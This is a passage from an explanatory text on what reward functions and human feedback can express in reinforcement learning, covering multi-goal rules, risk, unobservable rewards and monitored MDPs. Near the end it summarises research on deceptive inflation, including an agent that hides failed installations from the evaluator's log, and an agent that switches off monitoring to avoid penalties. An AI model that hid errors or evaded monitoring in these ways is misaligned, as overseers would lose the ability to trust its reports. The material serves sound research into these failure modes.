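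In a second experiment, Abel and colleagues used a small grid with a goal square, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways on each move. They chose two very cautious policies as acceptable. Next to the fire, both steer at right angles to the intended path and rely on slipping to make progress. They trained agents 50 times with a reward from the algorithm and 50 times with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. Agents with the algorithm's reward quickly learned an acceptable policy. Those with the usual reward came close but on average never matched one, because the usual reward favours slightly different behaviour.

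### Several goals at once

Developers often want an agent to satisfy several goals at once, each with its own reward. Skalse and Abate consider rules that rank policies by their expected returns on each goal. They prove that if any single Markov reward gives the same ranking of all policies, including random ones, then a weighted sum of the original rewards also does so. For example, punctuality plus twice the reward for careful handling is a valid combination. Four other natural rules have no single reward, except in cases where only one goal makes a difference or none does:

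| Rule | Example for a courier |
|---|---|
| Strict priority (lexicographic) | Compare safety first, and speed only if safety ties |
| Best worst case | Rank by whichever of safety and speed has the lower expected return |
| Number of targets met | Meet as many as possible of the targets for safety, speed and cost |
| Target first | Improve safety up to a target, then improve speed |

The best-worst-case rule can represent a preference for Diamond's coin toss. Let one reward be 1 if Ana gets the organ and the other be 1 if Ben does. Choosing Ana gives expected returns of 1 and 0, while the toss gives ½ and ½. The lower return is 0 for choosing Ana and ½ for the toss, so the rule ranks the toss higher. Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi, which states that, under similar conditions, a group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members'.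 Diamond was criticising Harsanyi's argument.

The result depends on whether the evaluator takes the lower number before or after averaging. One patient gets nothing in every run, so an evaluator who scored each run by its worse-off patient would give both the toss and choosing Ana a 0 every time. The toss scores higher only if the rule compares the patients' chances, which the evaluator can't observe in any single run.

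Strict priorities are easier to approximate. Suppose a doctor ranks treatments by the chance of survival and uses the chance of a painless recovery only to break ties. If survival scores 10,000 and painlessness scores 1, the ranking can be wrong only when the chances of survival differ by less than 1 in 10,000. With finitely many policies, a large enough score for survival makes the ranking exact. The impossibility proof relies on random policies, whose chances of survival can be arbitrarily close together.

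Representing strict priorities exactly takes more than one number. Melvin Hausner showed in 1953 that if preferences need not be continuous, scores become lists of numbers compared lexicographically, or entry by entry. Abel and Ho list a 2025 paper by Shakerinava and others that uses lexicographic goals in reinforcement learning.

### Avoiding risk

An ordinary learning agent chooses a 50% chance of 11 points over a certain 5, because the gamble averages 5.5. A cautious evaluator may prefer the certain 5. Economists often model such caution with a *concave* function, in which each extra point adds less value than the one before. With the square root, for example, the certain 5 is worth about 2.2, while the gamble is worth about 1.7 on average.

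An evaluator who scores whole runs can use the square root of the day's total points. This score is hard to split into Markov rewards because the same step would need different rewards depending on how many points the courier already has. Earning 5 points raises the score by 1 (from √4 to √9) for a courier who already has 4 points, but by about 2.2 for a courier who has none.

Skalse and Abate prove that this is a general problem. If two Markov rewards have the same discount factor of at least ½ and rank all conceivable infinite histories the same way, then one return is the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The standard concave functions of the return are all nonlinear, so no Markov reward can represent them. The proof requires agreement on every history that the states and actions allow, including any that a given environment makes impossible. In an environment where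 only one path leads to each state, the state records the past, and a suitable reward can exist. But the evaluator would need to know the environment in detail, and the reward might produce different behaviour in other environments.

The result also depends on the fixed discount factor. Suppose the evaluator gives a score of 1 − 2⁻ⁿ for *n* deliveries, without otherwise discounting. One delivery scores ½, two score ¾, and three score ⅞. This is the same as giving ½ for each delivery and halving the weight of everything after it, so the axioms of Bowling and colleagues allow it. The evaluator is cautious and prefers one certain delivery, worth ½, to a 50% chance of three, worth 7/16, although the 50% chance brings more deliveries on average.

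Scores can't represent some other kinds of caution. For example, a customer might rank couriers by the average number of deliveries minus three times the variance, which measures how much the number fluctuates. A guaranteed delivery is worth 1 and a guaranteed failure 0, but a 50% chance of a delivery is worth ½ − 3 × ¼ = −¼. She prefers a delivery to no delivery, but prefers no delivery to a 50% chance of one. This violates independence, so even scores for whole histories can't represent her preferences.

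Bowling and colleagues describe a game in which this kind of rule favours an agent with memory. The agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses to receive 0 or 1. If the penalty for variance is large enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first number, so that the total is always 1. An agent that can't remember the first number can't follow this policy. Adding that number to the state makes it possible to reward the policy, though no score can represent the customer's full ranking of lotteries.

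### Seventeen ways to specify a goal

Subramani and colleagues count one way of specifying goals as at least as expressive as another if it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can, in every finite environment. They consider policies that depend only on the current state but may include chance. Many of the 17 formalisms are incomparable, because each can express something that the other can't. In particular, each of these five can express a task that the other four can't:

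- LTL
- reward machines
- long-run average reward
- a nonlinear function of the expected return, such as preferring an average of exactly five deliveries to either more or fewer
- regularised reinforcement learning, which adds a term for the action probabilities themselves, for example to encourage unpredictable behaviour

Their definitions also make it possible to check which formalisms can favour the toss if the records don't show how the program chose a patient:

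| What ranks the policies | Examples | Can the toss beat both patients? |
|---|---|---|
| The average of a score for each history | Markov reward, reward machines, LTL, long-run average reward, a nonlinear function of each run's return | No |
| A nonlinear function of expected returns | The best-worst-case rule | Yes |
| Returns plus a term for the action probabilities | Regularised reinforcement learning | Yes |
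| A direct ranking of the policies | Any list that puts the toss first | Yes |

Adding memory can change a formalism's place within the first row but can never move it to another row. The other rows require information about the policy as a whole, such as its average results over many runs or its action probabilities. An evaluator who scores each outcome separately, with the scores averaged later, doesn't provide that information.

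A direct ranking of policies can express any preference, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that there is no practical way to optimise the most expressive formalisms they compare in general. They also note that many methods for learning a reward from human judgments assign a number to each step. Using such a method assumes that the person's goal can be expressed as a Markov reward.

Recent work extends the goals agents can pursue in practice. *Distributional* reinforcement learning predicts the possible returns and their probabilities, while ordinary methods predict only the average return. Abel and Ho point out that these extra predictions add no expressive power if the agent still ranks policies by the average. They also discuss a 2025 paper by Ávila Pires and others, which combines the distributional approach with a "stock", a running record of the rewards so far. This allows goals such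 as keeping a total within a given range. For example, a courier who should make between 10 and 12 deliveries a day has to know how many they have already made. The evaluator could already express this goal by scoring complete days, but the stock gives the agent the memory it needs to act on it.

### What the agent could have done

Skalse and Abate also discuss *modal* tasks, which depend on what is possible as well as on what happens. Their example is an instruction that the agent should always be able to return to its starting point, even if it never does.

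Two buildings have the same rooms, but the storeroom door opens from both sides in the first and locks behind anyone who enters in the second. In each building, a courier walks into the storeroom and leaves a parcel there. The records of the two runs are identical, but only the second courier has broken the instruction. No score based on the record can distinguish the two cases, just as with Dora's knee operation, where the harm depended on what would have happened without treatment. LTL has the same limitation, since its formulas describe only what happens in a run.

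An evaluator who knows the building can get around this by listing the rooms that have no way back and penalising the courier for entering them. Skalse and Abate prove that for any modal task and any one environment, some ordinary reward expresses the task. They also prove that no single reward expresses the task in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. They consider the first result of little practical use, because people use reinforcement learning largely for environments they can't describe in advance.

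Skalse and Abate give a practical reason to want such tasks anyway. A developer who trains a robot in a simulation may get some of the dangers wrong. A robot that has learned to stay out of states from which it could quickly reach danger has a margin for error, while one that has learned only to avoid the danger itself may go very close to it. To reward this margin directly, they let the reward depend on the environment's transition probabilities as well as on the agent's state and action.

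## Goals about facts the evaluator cannot observe

A record leaves out what the agent could have done, and usually much of what happened. For example, a photo of a closed box doesn't show whether the vase inside has cracked.

### The observation map

The *observation map* is the function from what is true of the world to what the evaluator sees. Assume first that it is deterministic, so that a given world state always produces the same photograph. If the parcel can be in the hall or on the porch, and the vase can be whole or cracked, there are four world states but only two photographs:

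| World state | Photograph | Customer's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, vase whole | Box in the hall | 1 |
| Porch, vase whole | Box on the porch | 2 |
| Hall, vase cracked | Box in the hall | 3 |
| Porch, vase cracked | Box on the porch | 4 |

Outcome feedback can express a preference over world states only if the preference ties every two states that look the same. The proof is short:

1. Take two states that produce the same photograph, such as "hall, whole" and "hall, cracked".
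2. Outcome feedback depends only on the outcomes shown. If the customer gives scores, both states get the score of that one photograph, so they tie.
3. If she compares pairs instead, putting the whole vase above the cracked one would mean putting the photograph above itself. The same verdict would then put the cracked vase above the whole one, which is a contradiction.
4. Her feedback therefore can't represent any preference that ranks one of these states above the other.

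Conversely, if a weak ordering ties states whenever they look the same, it amounts to a ranking of photographs, and the customer can express it. Four states have 75 weak orderings, and she can express three of them: the hall is better, the porch is better, or everything ties. Her own ranking isn't one of the three, so she can't express it however many photographs she judges.

This is Padoa's method applied to the evaluator's evidence. Two situations agree on everything in the photograph but differ on whether the vase is whole, so no rule that takes only the photograph as input can define "whole". As before, the result depends on which situations are possible. If vases cracked only on the porch, and always cracked there, the evaluator could tell from the photograph whether a vase was whole. But this would have to hold for everything a courier might do, including things a new courier tries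 for the first time.

An evaluator can express more preferences when the observation map is random. Suppose 30% of boxes with a cracked vase have a visible dent, compared with 10% of boxes with a whole one. The customer gives a box 1.5 if it has no dent and −3.5 if it has one. A whole vase then scores 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 3.5 = 1 on average, and a cracked vase scores 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 3.5 = 0. Many individual scores are misleading, but the averages are what she wants. Under a random map, two states have to tie only if they produce the same probability distribution over outcomes. These particular scores stop working if the courier starts replacing dented boxes.

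### Whose observations count

The agent and the evaluator may observe different things. Bowling and colleagues call a goal *subjective* if it concerns the agent's own observations, so that the agent can read or calculate the reward from them. For example, a courier who wants to finish by five o'clock can check a watch to see whether the goal was met. A goal is *objective* if it belongs to a designer who has a separate stream of observations and gives the agent the reward as an extra signal. For example, a customer unpacks a vase after the courier has left, finds a crack and withholds the tip. The courier can't work out the tip from the courier's own observations.

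The designer may observe everything the agent observes and more, and may also see the agent's actions. The axioms for Markov reward still apply, with the designer's histories in place of the agent's. Bowling and colleagues let the designer apply the discount before giving each reward, so the agent only has to add up the rewards it receives.

Despite its name, an objective goal ranks histories of the designer's observations, so it concerns the world only indirectly. If a customer posts the vase to a friend and never hears back, an objective goal can't express the customer's preferences about what happens to the vase after it is posted. The customer has the same problem with a photograph.

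### A reward that no experiment can reveal

People often pursue goals whose results they don't see. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the example of a woman in Dominica who donates to the Against Malaria Foundation and usually doesn't see the life she saves. Kosoy shows that if we model such goals by attaching rewards to hidden states of the world, an agent asked to maximise those rewards may be unable to learn anything useful.

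In her example, the agent always sees the same thing, say a blank screen, and has two buttons. The world behind the screen starts in a neutral state worth ½, and each press puts it in a good state worth 1 or a bad state worth 0. Under one hypothesis, the left button always leads to the good state and the right button to the bad one. Under the other, the buttons are swapped. The best policy is to always press left under the first hypothesis and right under the second. The agent knows what each state is worth, and it can undo any mistake with the next press. But the screen stays blank after every press, so no experiment favours either hypothesis.

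With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that knew the truth would get a return of ½ + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9.5. An agent that considers both hypotheses equally likely expects 5 from any policy. The difference of 4.5 is its *regret*, the return it loses by not knowing the environment from the start, and more practice does not reduce it.

The agent could treat its own estimate, ½ at every step, as the reward. Kosoy points out that this preserves the expected return of every policy but hides the regret. No policy gets more than ½ per step under the new reward, so the agent appears optimal.

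Kosoy says this reward is *entirely unobservable*. She compares it to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition, and even existence, makes no difference to how the world behaves.

### States defined by their consequences

Kosoy's solution is to attach rewards to *instrumental states*, which she defines by the observable consequences of everything the agent might do. The definition builds up one step at a time:

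- A one-step instrumental state gives the probability of each observation after each action.
- A two-step state gives the same probabilities and, for each observation that can occur, the one-step state that follows it.
- Longer states continue in the same way, and a full instrumental state covers every number of steps.

Kosoy proves that if two instrumental states give the same probabilities under every policy, they are the same state. The good and bad states behind the blank screen are therefore a single instrumental state and must have the same reward. "Hall, whole" and "hall, cracked" look the same in a photograph, but they are different instrumental states because opening the box has a different result in each.

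An *instrumental reward function* is a continuous, affine function of instrumental states. *Affine* means that the reward for a mixture of states is the weighted average of their rewards. If a state amounts to a 30% chance of state A and a 70% chance of state B, its reward is 0.3 times the reward for A plus 0.7 times the reward for B. This resembles the rule for scoring lotteries, but it excludes more functions, because different mixtures can amount to the same instrumental state and must therefore have the same reward.

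For example, a pharmacist has sealed vials of a medicine and two reagents. One reagent shows whether a vial is pure, and the other shows whether it is strong. Either reagent spoils the vial, so the pharmacist can use only one of them on each. There are two batches:

- In the first batch, half the vials are both pure and strong, and half are neither.
- In the second batch, half the vials are pure but weak, and half are strong but impure.

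In both batches, each reagent gives a positive result half the time. If the pharmacist draws one vial at random from a batch, no experiment on it gives evidence about which batch it came from, so the vial is in the same instrumental state either way. A reward of 1 for a vial that is both pure and strong averages ½ in the first batch and 0 in the second. This natural-seeming reward is not instrumental because it gives two values to one instrumental state.

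A reward of 1 for each good quality averages 1 in both batches, so it passes. The pharmacist can also estimate it by tossing a coin to choose a reagent, then writing down 2 for a positive result and 0 for a negative one. The average is 2 for vials with both qualities, 1 for vials with one and 0 for vials with neither.

Kosoy's main theorem generalises this example. An experiment is a policy that can stop, together with a number to report after each possible history. It must stop with probability 1 in every environment, and the numbers must lie within fixed limits. A reward is a continuous affine function of instrumental states exactly when some such experiment gives an *unbiased* estimate of it, meaning one whose average equals the reward.

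One half of the proof shows that if a reward is the average result of an experiment, it must be affine and continuous. It is affine because when the agent faces a mixture of two states, the experiment's results are a mixture too. For continuity, Kosoy shows that the chance of any such experiment running for more than *n* steps approaches zero uniformly across all environments as *n* grows, so two states that behave alike for long enough must give nearly the same average.

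The other half starts with a reward and constructs an experiment. If the reward depends on only finitely many steps, the agent can choose its actions at random and scale up the results, as the pharmacist did. Any other continuous affine reward is the sum of a finite-step approximation and a series of shrinking corrections, so the agent picks one of these terms at random, measures it, and scales up the result. Because of this scaling, the estimates for a reward between 0 and 1 may range from −2 to 2.

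Continuity excludes goals such as "the bell will ring one day", just as it excluded "eventually reach the customer" earlier.

### Unseen or untestable

Kosoy illustrates her definition with Clippy, an imaginary agent that wants to make paperclips. Clippy stands outside a black box with levers that control machinery for bending the scrap metal inside. Sounds from the box give only hints about the results, and mice run around inside and wreck things. Clippy can open a shutter and look through a window, but this makes the machinery thrash about and ruin the metal's shape. To make paperclips and keep them, Clippy has to leave the shutter closed most of the time.

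Clippy cannot see the paperclips while the shutter is closed, but it can open the shutter to count them. Each count is correct for the moment the shutter opened, and Clippy can use these counts to learn which levers work. Opening the shutter also destroys the paperclips, so an agent that wanted to see paperclips would have to destroy them each time to get any reward.

An evaluator can use occasional tests in the same way. Suppose the customer orders many vases and opens one box in 100 at random, after the courier has gone. She tips 100 if the vase is whole and nothing otherwise, so the courier earns an average of 1 for each whole vase delivered, including those in boxes she never opens. This works only if the courier can't predict which box she will open.

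| Kind of fact | Example | Can feedback depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | The box is on the porch | Yes |
| Unseen but testable | The vase is cracked | Yes, if the evaluator sometimes tests it |
| Untestable | The world behind the blank screen is in the good state | No |

An agent may also need tests when it sees everything around it. Kosoy imagines a robot that must sort solid gold and solid silver balls by weight. It can see the colour and position of every ball, but doesn't know which metal is heavier until it weighs one. Kosoy proves that when the agent observes the full state, as here, the regret per step can shrink to zero as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The proof assumes that no mistake is irreversible and that the tests have a bounded average length. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the regret bound shrinks like the cube root of 1 − γ, while the corresponding bound for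 visible rewards shrinks like the square root. Longer tests make the first bound larger.

A fact can also stop being testable. If a robot spills water and the floor dries without a mark, nobody who arrives later can tell that it happened. Kosoy allows for this with *semi-instrumental* rewards, which depend on both the history the agent has observed and the present state. An agent that forgets the history may never be able to estimate the reward again. She still prefers purely instrumental rewards as a model of goal-directed behaviour, because any policy is optimal under some semi-instrumental reward, so semi-instrumental rewards do little to distinguish intelligent from unintelligent behaviour.

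### Caring about what no test reveals

People care about untestable facts. A man may want to know that a friend had forgiven him before dying, even if the friend told nobody and left no trace. That desire makes sense, and it can guide action. In the blank-screen example, an agent that started out 90% confident in the left button should press it, but nothing it observes would correct that belief if it was wrong. Kosoy's restriction limits her to goals that an agent can get better at pursuing, but it doesn't show that other goals make no sense.

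She discusses one case in which the restriction seems to exclude too much, the agent's own destruction. A bodyguard robot may have to block bullets with its body to save someone's life. Whether the sacrifice was worthwhile depends on what happens afterwards, when the robot no longer observes anything. Kosoy considers several ways to represent this:

- *A special observation for death.* The agent receives it forever after its destruction and never before. Every future after death then looks the same, so the person's survival and the person's death get the same reward.
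- *A ghost.* The agent assumes that it will continue to receive observations of the world, though its actions no longer have any effect. Different futures can then have different rewards, but Kosoy considers the construction fragile and unlikely to produce reasonable behaviour.
- *Unobservable rewards after death only.* The agent acts on its prior beliefs about the different futures. This represents the sacrifice easily, at the cost of any guarantee that the agent will learn.
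- *An advisor.* The agent consults someone outside it about irreversible steps, and its reward must be testable only while it is alive. Kosoy thinks that a guarantee of learning is plausible here but leaves the proof for later. If the advisor would act to shut the agent down, an agent of this kind would help with its own shutdown.

Whether a fact can be tested depends on who is observing. The bodyguard can't find out whether the person survived, but the person's family can. In Bowling and colleagues' terms, survival can be part of an objective goal even when the agent cannot observe it. An evaluator could score the runs of earlier robots, including those that ended in destruction, and use the scores to train the next one.

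### When the agent does not always see the reward

A household robot spills water while its owner is out. She would have penalised the spill if she had been home, but the robot gets no feedback. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) adapts the standard model of reinforcement learning to cases like this. The environment generates a reward at every step, and a separate process, the *monitor*, determines whether the agent sees it. When the monitor is off, the agent receives the symbol ⊥ ("unobservable") instead of a number. The agent should maximise the true rewards, whether or not it sees them, plus any reward attached to monitoring itself, such as a negative reward for asking to be monitored.

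If we instead model the spill as a delayed penalty, which the robot gets when the owner comes home to a wet floor, the robot may still avoid it. The water may dry before then, or the robot may learn to spill it only where she won't notice. Parisi and colleagues argue that her silence shouldn't count as indifference.

An agent that treats unobserved rewards as zero can choose a much worse option. In their example, an agent moves between three places, A, B and C. The round trip between A and B gives a reward of −10 on one leg and 2 on the other, for a total of −8. The round trip between B and C gives −1 and 1, for a total of 0. If the agent can turn monitoring off without penalty, it will choose the trip between A and B, turn monitoring off for the −10 leg and conclude that it is earning 2.

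Parisi and colleagues found the same behaviour in experiments on a nine-cell grid with a goal worth 1 and, in two of three versions, penalty cells worth −10. Each monitored step reduced the agent's reward by 0.2. Agents that treated ⊥ as zero walked through the penalty cells unmonitored. Agents that discarded all unmonitored steps learned to act well only under monitoring. Only one method found the best policy in all three versions. It kept a running average of the rewards it had seen for each action in each cell and used that average whenever the monitor was off, so it still counted penalties it could not observe.

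They prove that this method converges to an optimal policy under three conditions:

- The agent can always get from any combination of environment state and monitor state to any other.
- For every action in every state, the agent will eventually see the reward if it explores forever.
- The monitor is *truthful*, meaning that it shows either the true reward or ⊥.

The customer with the photograph fails the third condition. When the vase has cracked, she gives the box full marks instead of staying silent, so a running average of her scores converges to the wrong number. Truthful monitoring suits evaluators who know when they can't judge, so those who guess at hidden facts need separate treatment.

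Even when every reward is observable somewhere, an agent may have to forgo reward to observe it. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that can collect a small coin nearby or a large coin further away, but sees what coins are worth only after pressing a button. Many learning algorithms explore by assuming that anything unknown has a high reward. An agent that does this assumes that both coins are equally valuable, takes the nearer one, and learns nothing about what either is worth. To find out, it first has to press the button, which earns no reward and would be useless if it already knew the coins' values.

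### Rewards the agent never sees

If some rewards never appear, many different reward functions fit everything that the agent could observe. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, classify problems by what these functions have in common:

- A problem is *solvable* if some policy is optimal for all of them.
- It is *unsolvable* if no policy is.
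- It is *hopeless* if every policy is optimal for at least one of them, as when the agent never sees any reward at all.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a problem is unsolvable if even one reward is never observable. The two definitions can classify the same problem differently. If a hidden reward can't exceed 1 and reaching it always incurs a penalty of 5, reaching it is never worthwhile, so some policy may still be optimal for every value the hidden reward could have.

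For unsolvable problems, Parisi and colleagues proposed a *minimax-optimal* policy, which assumes that every reward the agent can never see has its lowest possible value. In an example from Kazemipour and colleagues, going up leads to gold bars and going right leads to a snake. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent never observes which. An agent following this policy takes the gold, even if the treasure is there.

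This is hard to put into practice because the agent doesn't know in advance which rewards are unobservable. An optimistic agent will keep trying to observe them forever, while a pessimistic one may give up on rewards that are merely hard to observe. Kazemipour and colleagues devised the first algorithm for this setting, which alternates between exploring to observe rewards and acting on worst-case assumptions about those it has never observed. They prove that the experience it needs to behave near-optimally by the minimax standard grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

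However, the feedback doesn't require an agent to be cautious. A hopeful agent that goes left has the same evidence as a cautious agent that takes the gold.

Another approach is to generalise from the observed rewards. Mohammedalamen and Bowling simulated a robot that waters eight plants in a room, earning 1 for watering a dry plant and losing 1 for watering a wet one. They trained a neural network on the rewards the robot saw and used the network's predictions when the monitor was off. The robot still performed nearly optimally in some environments that are formally unsolvable. A table with a separate entry for each situation can't achieve this, because it contains no information about situations in which the monitor was never on.

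The feedback still doesn't determine the unseen rewards, and the network fills them in by treating similar plants alike. Mohammedalamen and Bowling found that when that similarity is misleading, robots extrapolate rewards incorrectly and behave badly. They call this *overgeneralisation*. For example, a robot that had received feedback only on thirsty houseplants might overwater a cactus.

To reduce this risk, the method trains several reward models on the same observed rewards. These models tend to disagree about unfamiliar situations. Each training step samples *N* reward models and improves the policy against the average of the *k* that rate it lowest. Setting *k* equal to *N* adds no caution, and a smaller *k* makes the robot more careful. The method can protect the cactus only if at least some of the models predict that watering it is bad.

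## What feedback reveals when the evaluator guesses at hidden facts

The monitors described above showed either the true reward or nothing. When human evaluators can't see part of a run, they usually guess what happened and judge the run by that guess. How much a learner can infer from their verdicts depends on the information it has about those guesses.

### An evaluator who sees everything

To see what guessing changes, first take an evaluator who sees complete histories and compares them in pairs. Under the model of human error from the example of customers A and B, known as the *Boltzmann choice model*, she picks history *h*₁ over history *h*₂ with probability

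P(*h*₁ over *h*₂) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(G(*h*₁) − G(*h*₂))))

Here G is the return of a history, and β is a positive number that measures how reliably she picks the better of two histories. As with the customers, how often she chooses each history shows how far apart their returns are. If β is known, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every history up to a constant added to all of them. This constant never changes which policy is best.

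Comparisons of whole runs don't determine the reward at each step. Suppose a courier has to cross a bridge before every delivery. Rewards of 0 for the crossing and 5 for the delivery give the same total as rewards of 3 and 2, so comparing whole runs can't show which pair is right. Skalse and colleagues prove that such comparisons leave open exactly this kind of shift, the potential shaping described earlier, along with the rewards for steps that no run can reach. Not knowing the rewards for unreachable steps does no harm until the environment changes, for example when a closed tunnel opens.

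Comparing shorter fragments reveals more. If the evaluator can compare a single bridge crossing with an empty fragment, which is worth 0, how often she chooses the crossing reveals its reward. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of arbitrary fragments determine all rewards except those for impossible steps.

### The belief matrix

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends this model to an evaluator who sees only part of each run. She assigns a probability to every history that could have produced what she sees and compares outcomes by their expected returns under those probabilities.

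For example, an assistant works for two hours while its owner sleeps. In each hour it can sort her email or do nothing, but the log she reads covers only the first hour. Whatever the log shows, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant did nothing in the second hour. Her beliefs form a matrix B, with a row for each log and a column for each history:

| Log | Nothing, nothing | Nothing, sorted | Sorted, nothing | Sorted, sorted |
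|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Sorted email" | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Multiplying B by the list of returns gives the return the evaluator expects for each log. The choice formula is the same, but uses these expected returns in place of the true ones.

The mathematics works even if the evaluator's beliefs are unreasonable. A careful evaluator could calculate her beliefs by Bayes' rule, but she would need a prior over the policies the assistant might follow. Lang and colleagues note that if she knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly, her estimates would be right on average, even if she saw nothing. Her estimates go wrong for policies she didn't expect.

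### What the feedback leaves open

Suppose both histories behind the blank log have a return of 1. The owner then expects a return of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1. If the returns are 0 and 10 instead, she expects 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, so her feedback on the blank log is the same in both cases.

The two lists of returns differ by −1 and 9, which average to zero under her beliefs. The *kernel* of B contains every list of numbers that averages to zero in this way for every log. Adding a member of the kernel to the true returns never changes the feedback. If ten histories share a log, for example, nine of their returns can vary freely as long as the tenth keeps the average under her beliefs the same.

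Other comparisons can reduce this freedom, because returns usually have to be sums of rewards for single steps. Let Γ be the matrix that turns a list of rewards into a list of returns. The *image* of Γ contains all the returns that some reward function can generate. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function G̃ fits all of the evaluator's feedback exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + *c*

where G is the true return function, *c* is a constant, and G′ belongs to both the kernel of B and the image of Γ. They call this overlap the *ambiguity*. The proof uses the same idea as the fully observed case. Choice frequencies reveal the differences between the expected values of the logs, so G̃ and G must give every log the same expected value, apart from a constant.

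In the email example, the ambiguity depends on what the assistant does in the second hour. Suppose an hour of sorting email earns *d* and an idle hour earns *a*, regardless of which hour it is. The owner values the blank log at 1.9*a* + 0.1*d* and the other log at 0.9*a* + 1.1*d*, so the difference between them is *d* − *a*. If the returns behind the blank log were 1 and 1, *a* and *d* would both be ½, and she would choose each log half the time. If they were 0 and 10, *a* would be 0 and *d* would be 10, and she would almost always choose the log that shows sorting. Comparing the two logs therefore removes the ambiguity.

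Now suppose the job in the second hour is to back up her files, which has its own reward. Both logs then contain the same mixture, a 90% chance of no backup and a 10% chance of a backup. Comparing them shows how much the email is worth, but not the backup. The return could be 1 with or without a backup, which would make the backup pointless. It could also be 0 without a backup and 10 with one, which would make the backup the most valuable thing the assistant can do.

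Random observations can also leave ambiguity, even if each state produces its own pattern. Suppose a machine can be in one of three conditions and shows a red, green or white light at random:

| Condition | Red | Green | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

Each condition produces a distinct pattern of flashes, so anyone who could watch many flashes from the same machine would learn its condition. Now suppose an evaluator sees only one flash and initially considers the three conditions equally likely. If the conditions are worth 0, 0 and 3, she expects 1 after a red, green or white flash. She also expects 1 after every flash if they are all worth 1, so her feedback can't distinguish the two cases. This happens because condition 3 produces each color with the same probability as a fair coin toss between the other two conditions.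 The flash probabilities come from Lang and colleagues, who use them to show that distinct patterns aren't enough for feedback to reveal the returns. If no two mixtures of histories give the same probabilities of observations, feedback from an evaluator who uses Bayes' rule and rules out no history in advance reveals all the returns, up to a constant.

### A learner that ignores the guesses

Standard training from human comparisons assumes that the evaluator saw everything. The learner treats each verdict as a judgment of what the system actually did, even though the evaluator was judging what she thought it did. If each history always produces the same log, then with unlimited comparisons the learner gives each history the value the evaluator expects it to have after seeing its log. Training then favours the policy whose logs look best to her. Lang and colleagues point out that direct preference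 optimisation, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

They describe the resulting errors by comparing how good a run looks with how good it is. The *overestimation error* of a run is the amount by which the evaluator overrates it, or zero if she doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which she underrates it, or zero. Averaging over a policy's runs gives the policy's errors, and two kinds of bad behaviour follow:

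- *Deceptive inflation:* compared with a reference policy, a policy has a higher overestimation error and looks better to the evaluator.
- *Overjustification:* compared with a reference policy, a policy has a lower underestimation error and a lower true return.

The definition of deceptive inflation doesn't mention intentions, so a very simple program can meet it. For overjustification, Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour each week. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. Explaining it for the whole hour would inform the adviser better but waste time better used for planning.

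Their theorem compares a policy that is truly best but doesn't look best with a policy that looks best but isn't. If observations are deterministic, the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best one. The argument is short:

1. For any policy, apparent value minus true value equals overestimation error minus underestimation error.
2. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so this difference is larger for it.
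3. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error or both.
4. A higher overestimation error, together with its better appearance, is deceptive inflation. A lower underestimation error, together with its lower true value, is overjustification.

### Hiding a failed installation

Lang and colleagues illustrate both errors with an agent that installs software and an evaluator who reads only the log. In the first task, the agent installs drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on the card. It can also discard error messages by adding a standard suffix to the installation command. A successful installation appears in the log either way, but a failed one leaves no trace if the agent added the suffix.

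In one version, the drivers are worth 1, CUDA is worth 10, a visible failure costs 5 and a hidden failure costs 6. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator has to guess whether the agent stopped after the drivers or hid a failure. The policies compare as follows when CUDA has a 50% chance of installing and she considers both explanations equally likely:

| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
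|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors looks best to the evaluator because a visible failure gives a total of −4, while she thinks a log that doesn't mention CUDA is equally likely to mean a total of 1 or −5, which averages −2. This is deceptive inflation. She can prevent it by being more suspicious of such logs. If she thinks the chance that one hides a failure is above 5/6, or about 83%, normal logging looks better to her than hiding errors.

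The evaluator's suspicion causes a different problem when the installation is unlikely to work. Suppose the chance of success is 10% and the evaluator is 90% sure that a log without CUDA hides a failure. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, which has a true value of 1, but the evaluator's suspicion gives stopping an apparent value of −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with normal logging has a true and apparent value of −2.5, so the learner chooses that instead. Choosing a worse action to avoid appearing to hide a failure is a form of overjustification.

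Changing how suspicious the evaluator is does not fix this version of the task. Stopping always leaves the suspicious log, while an attempt with hidden errors leaves it only when the installation fails, so hiding errors always looks better to the evaluator than stopping. When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, stopping is the best policy, but a learner that ignores the evaluator's beliefs never chooses it.

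### Proving a successful installation

In the second task, the agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Normal logging shows only errors, so a successful installation of NumPy looks the same as no attempt. A verbose setting also shows successes, but the evaluator dislikes long logs.

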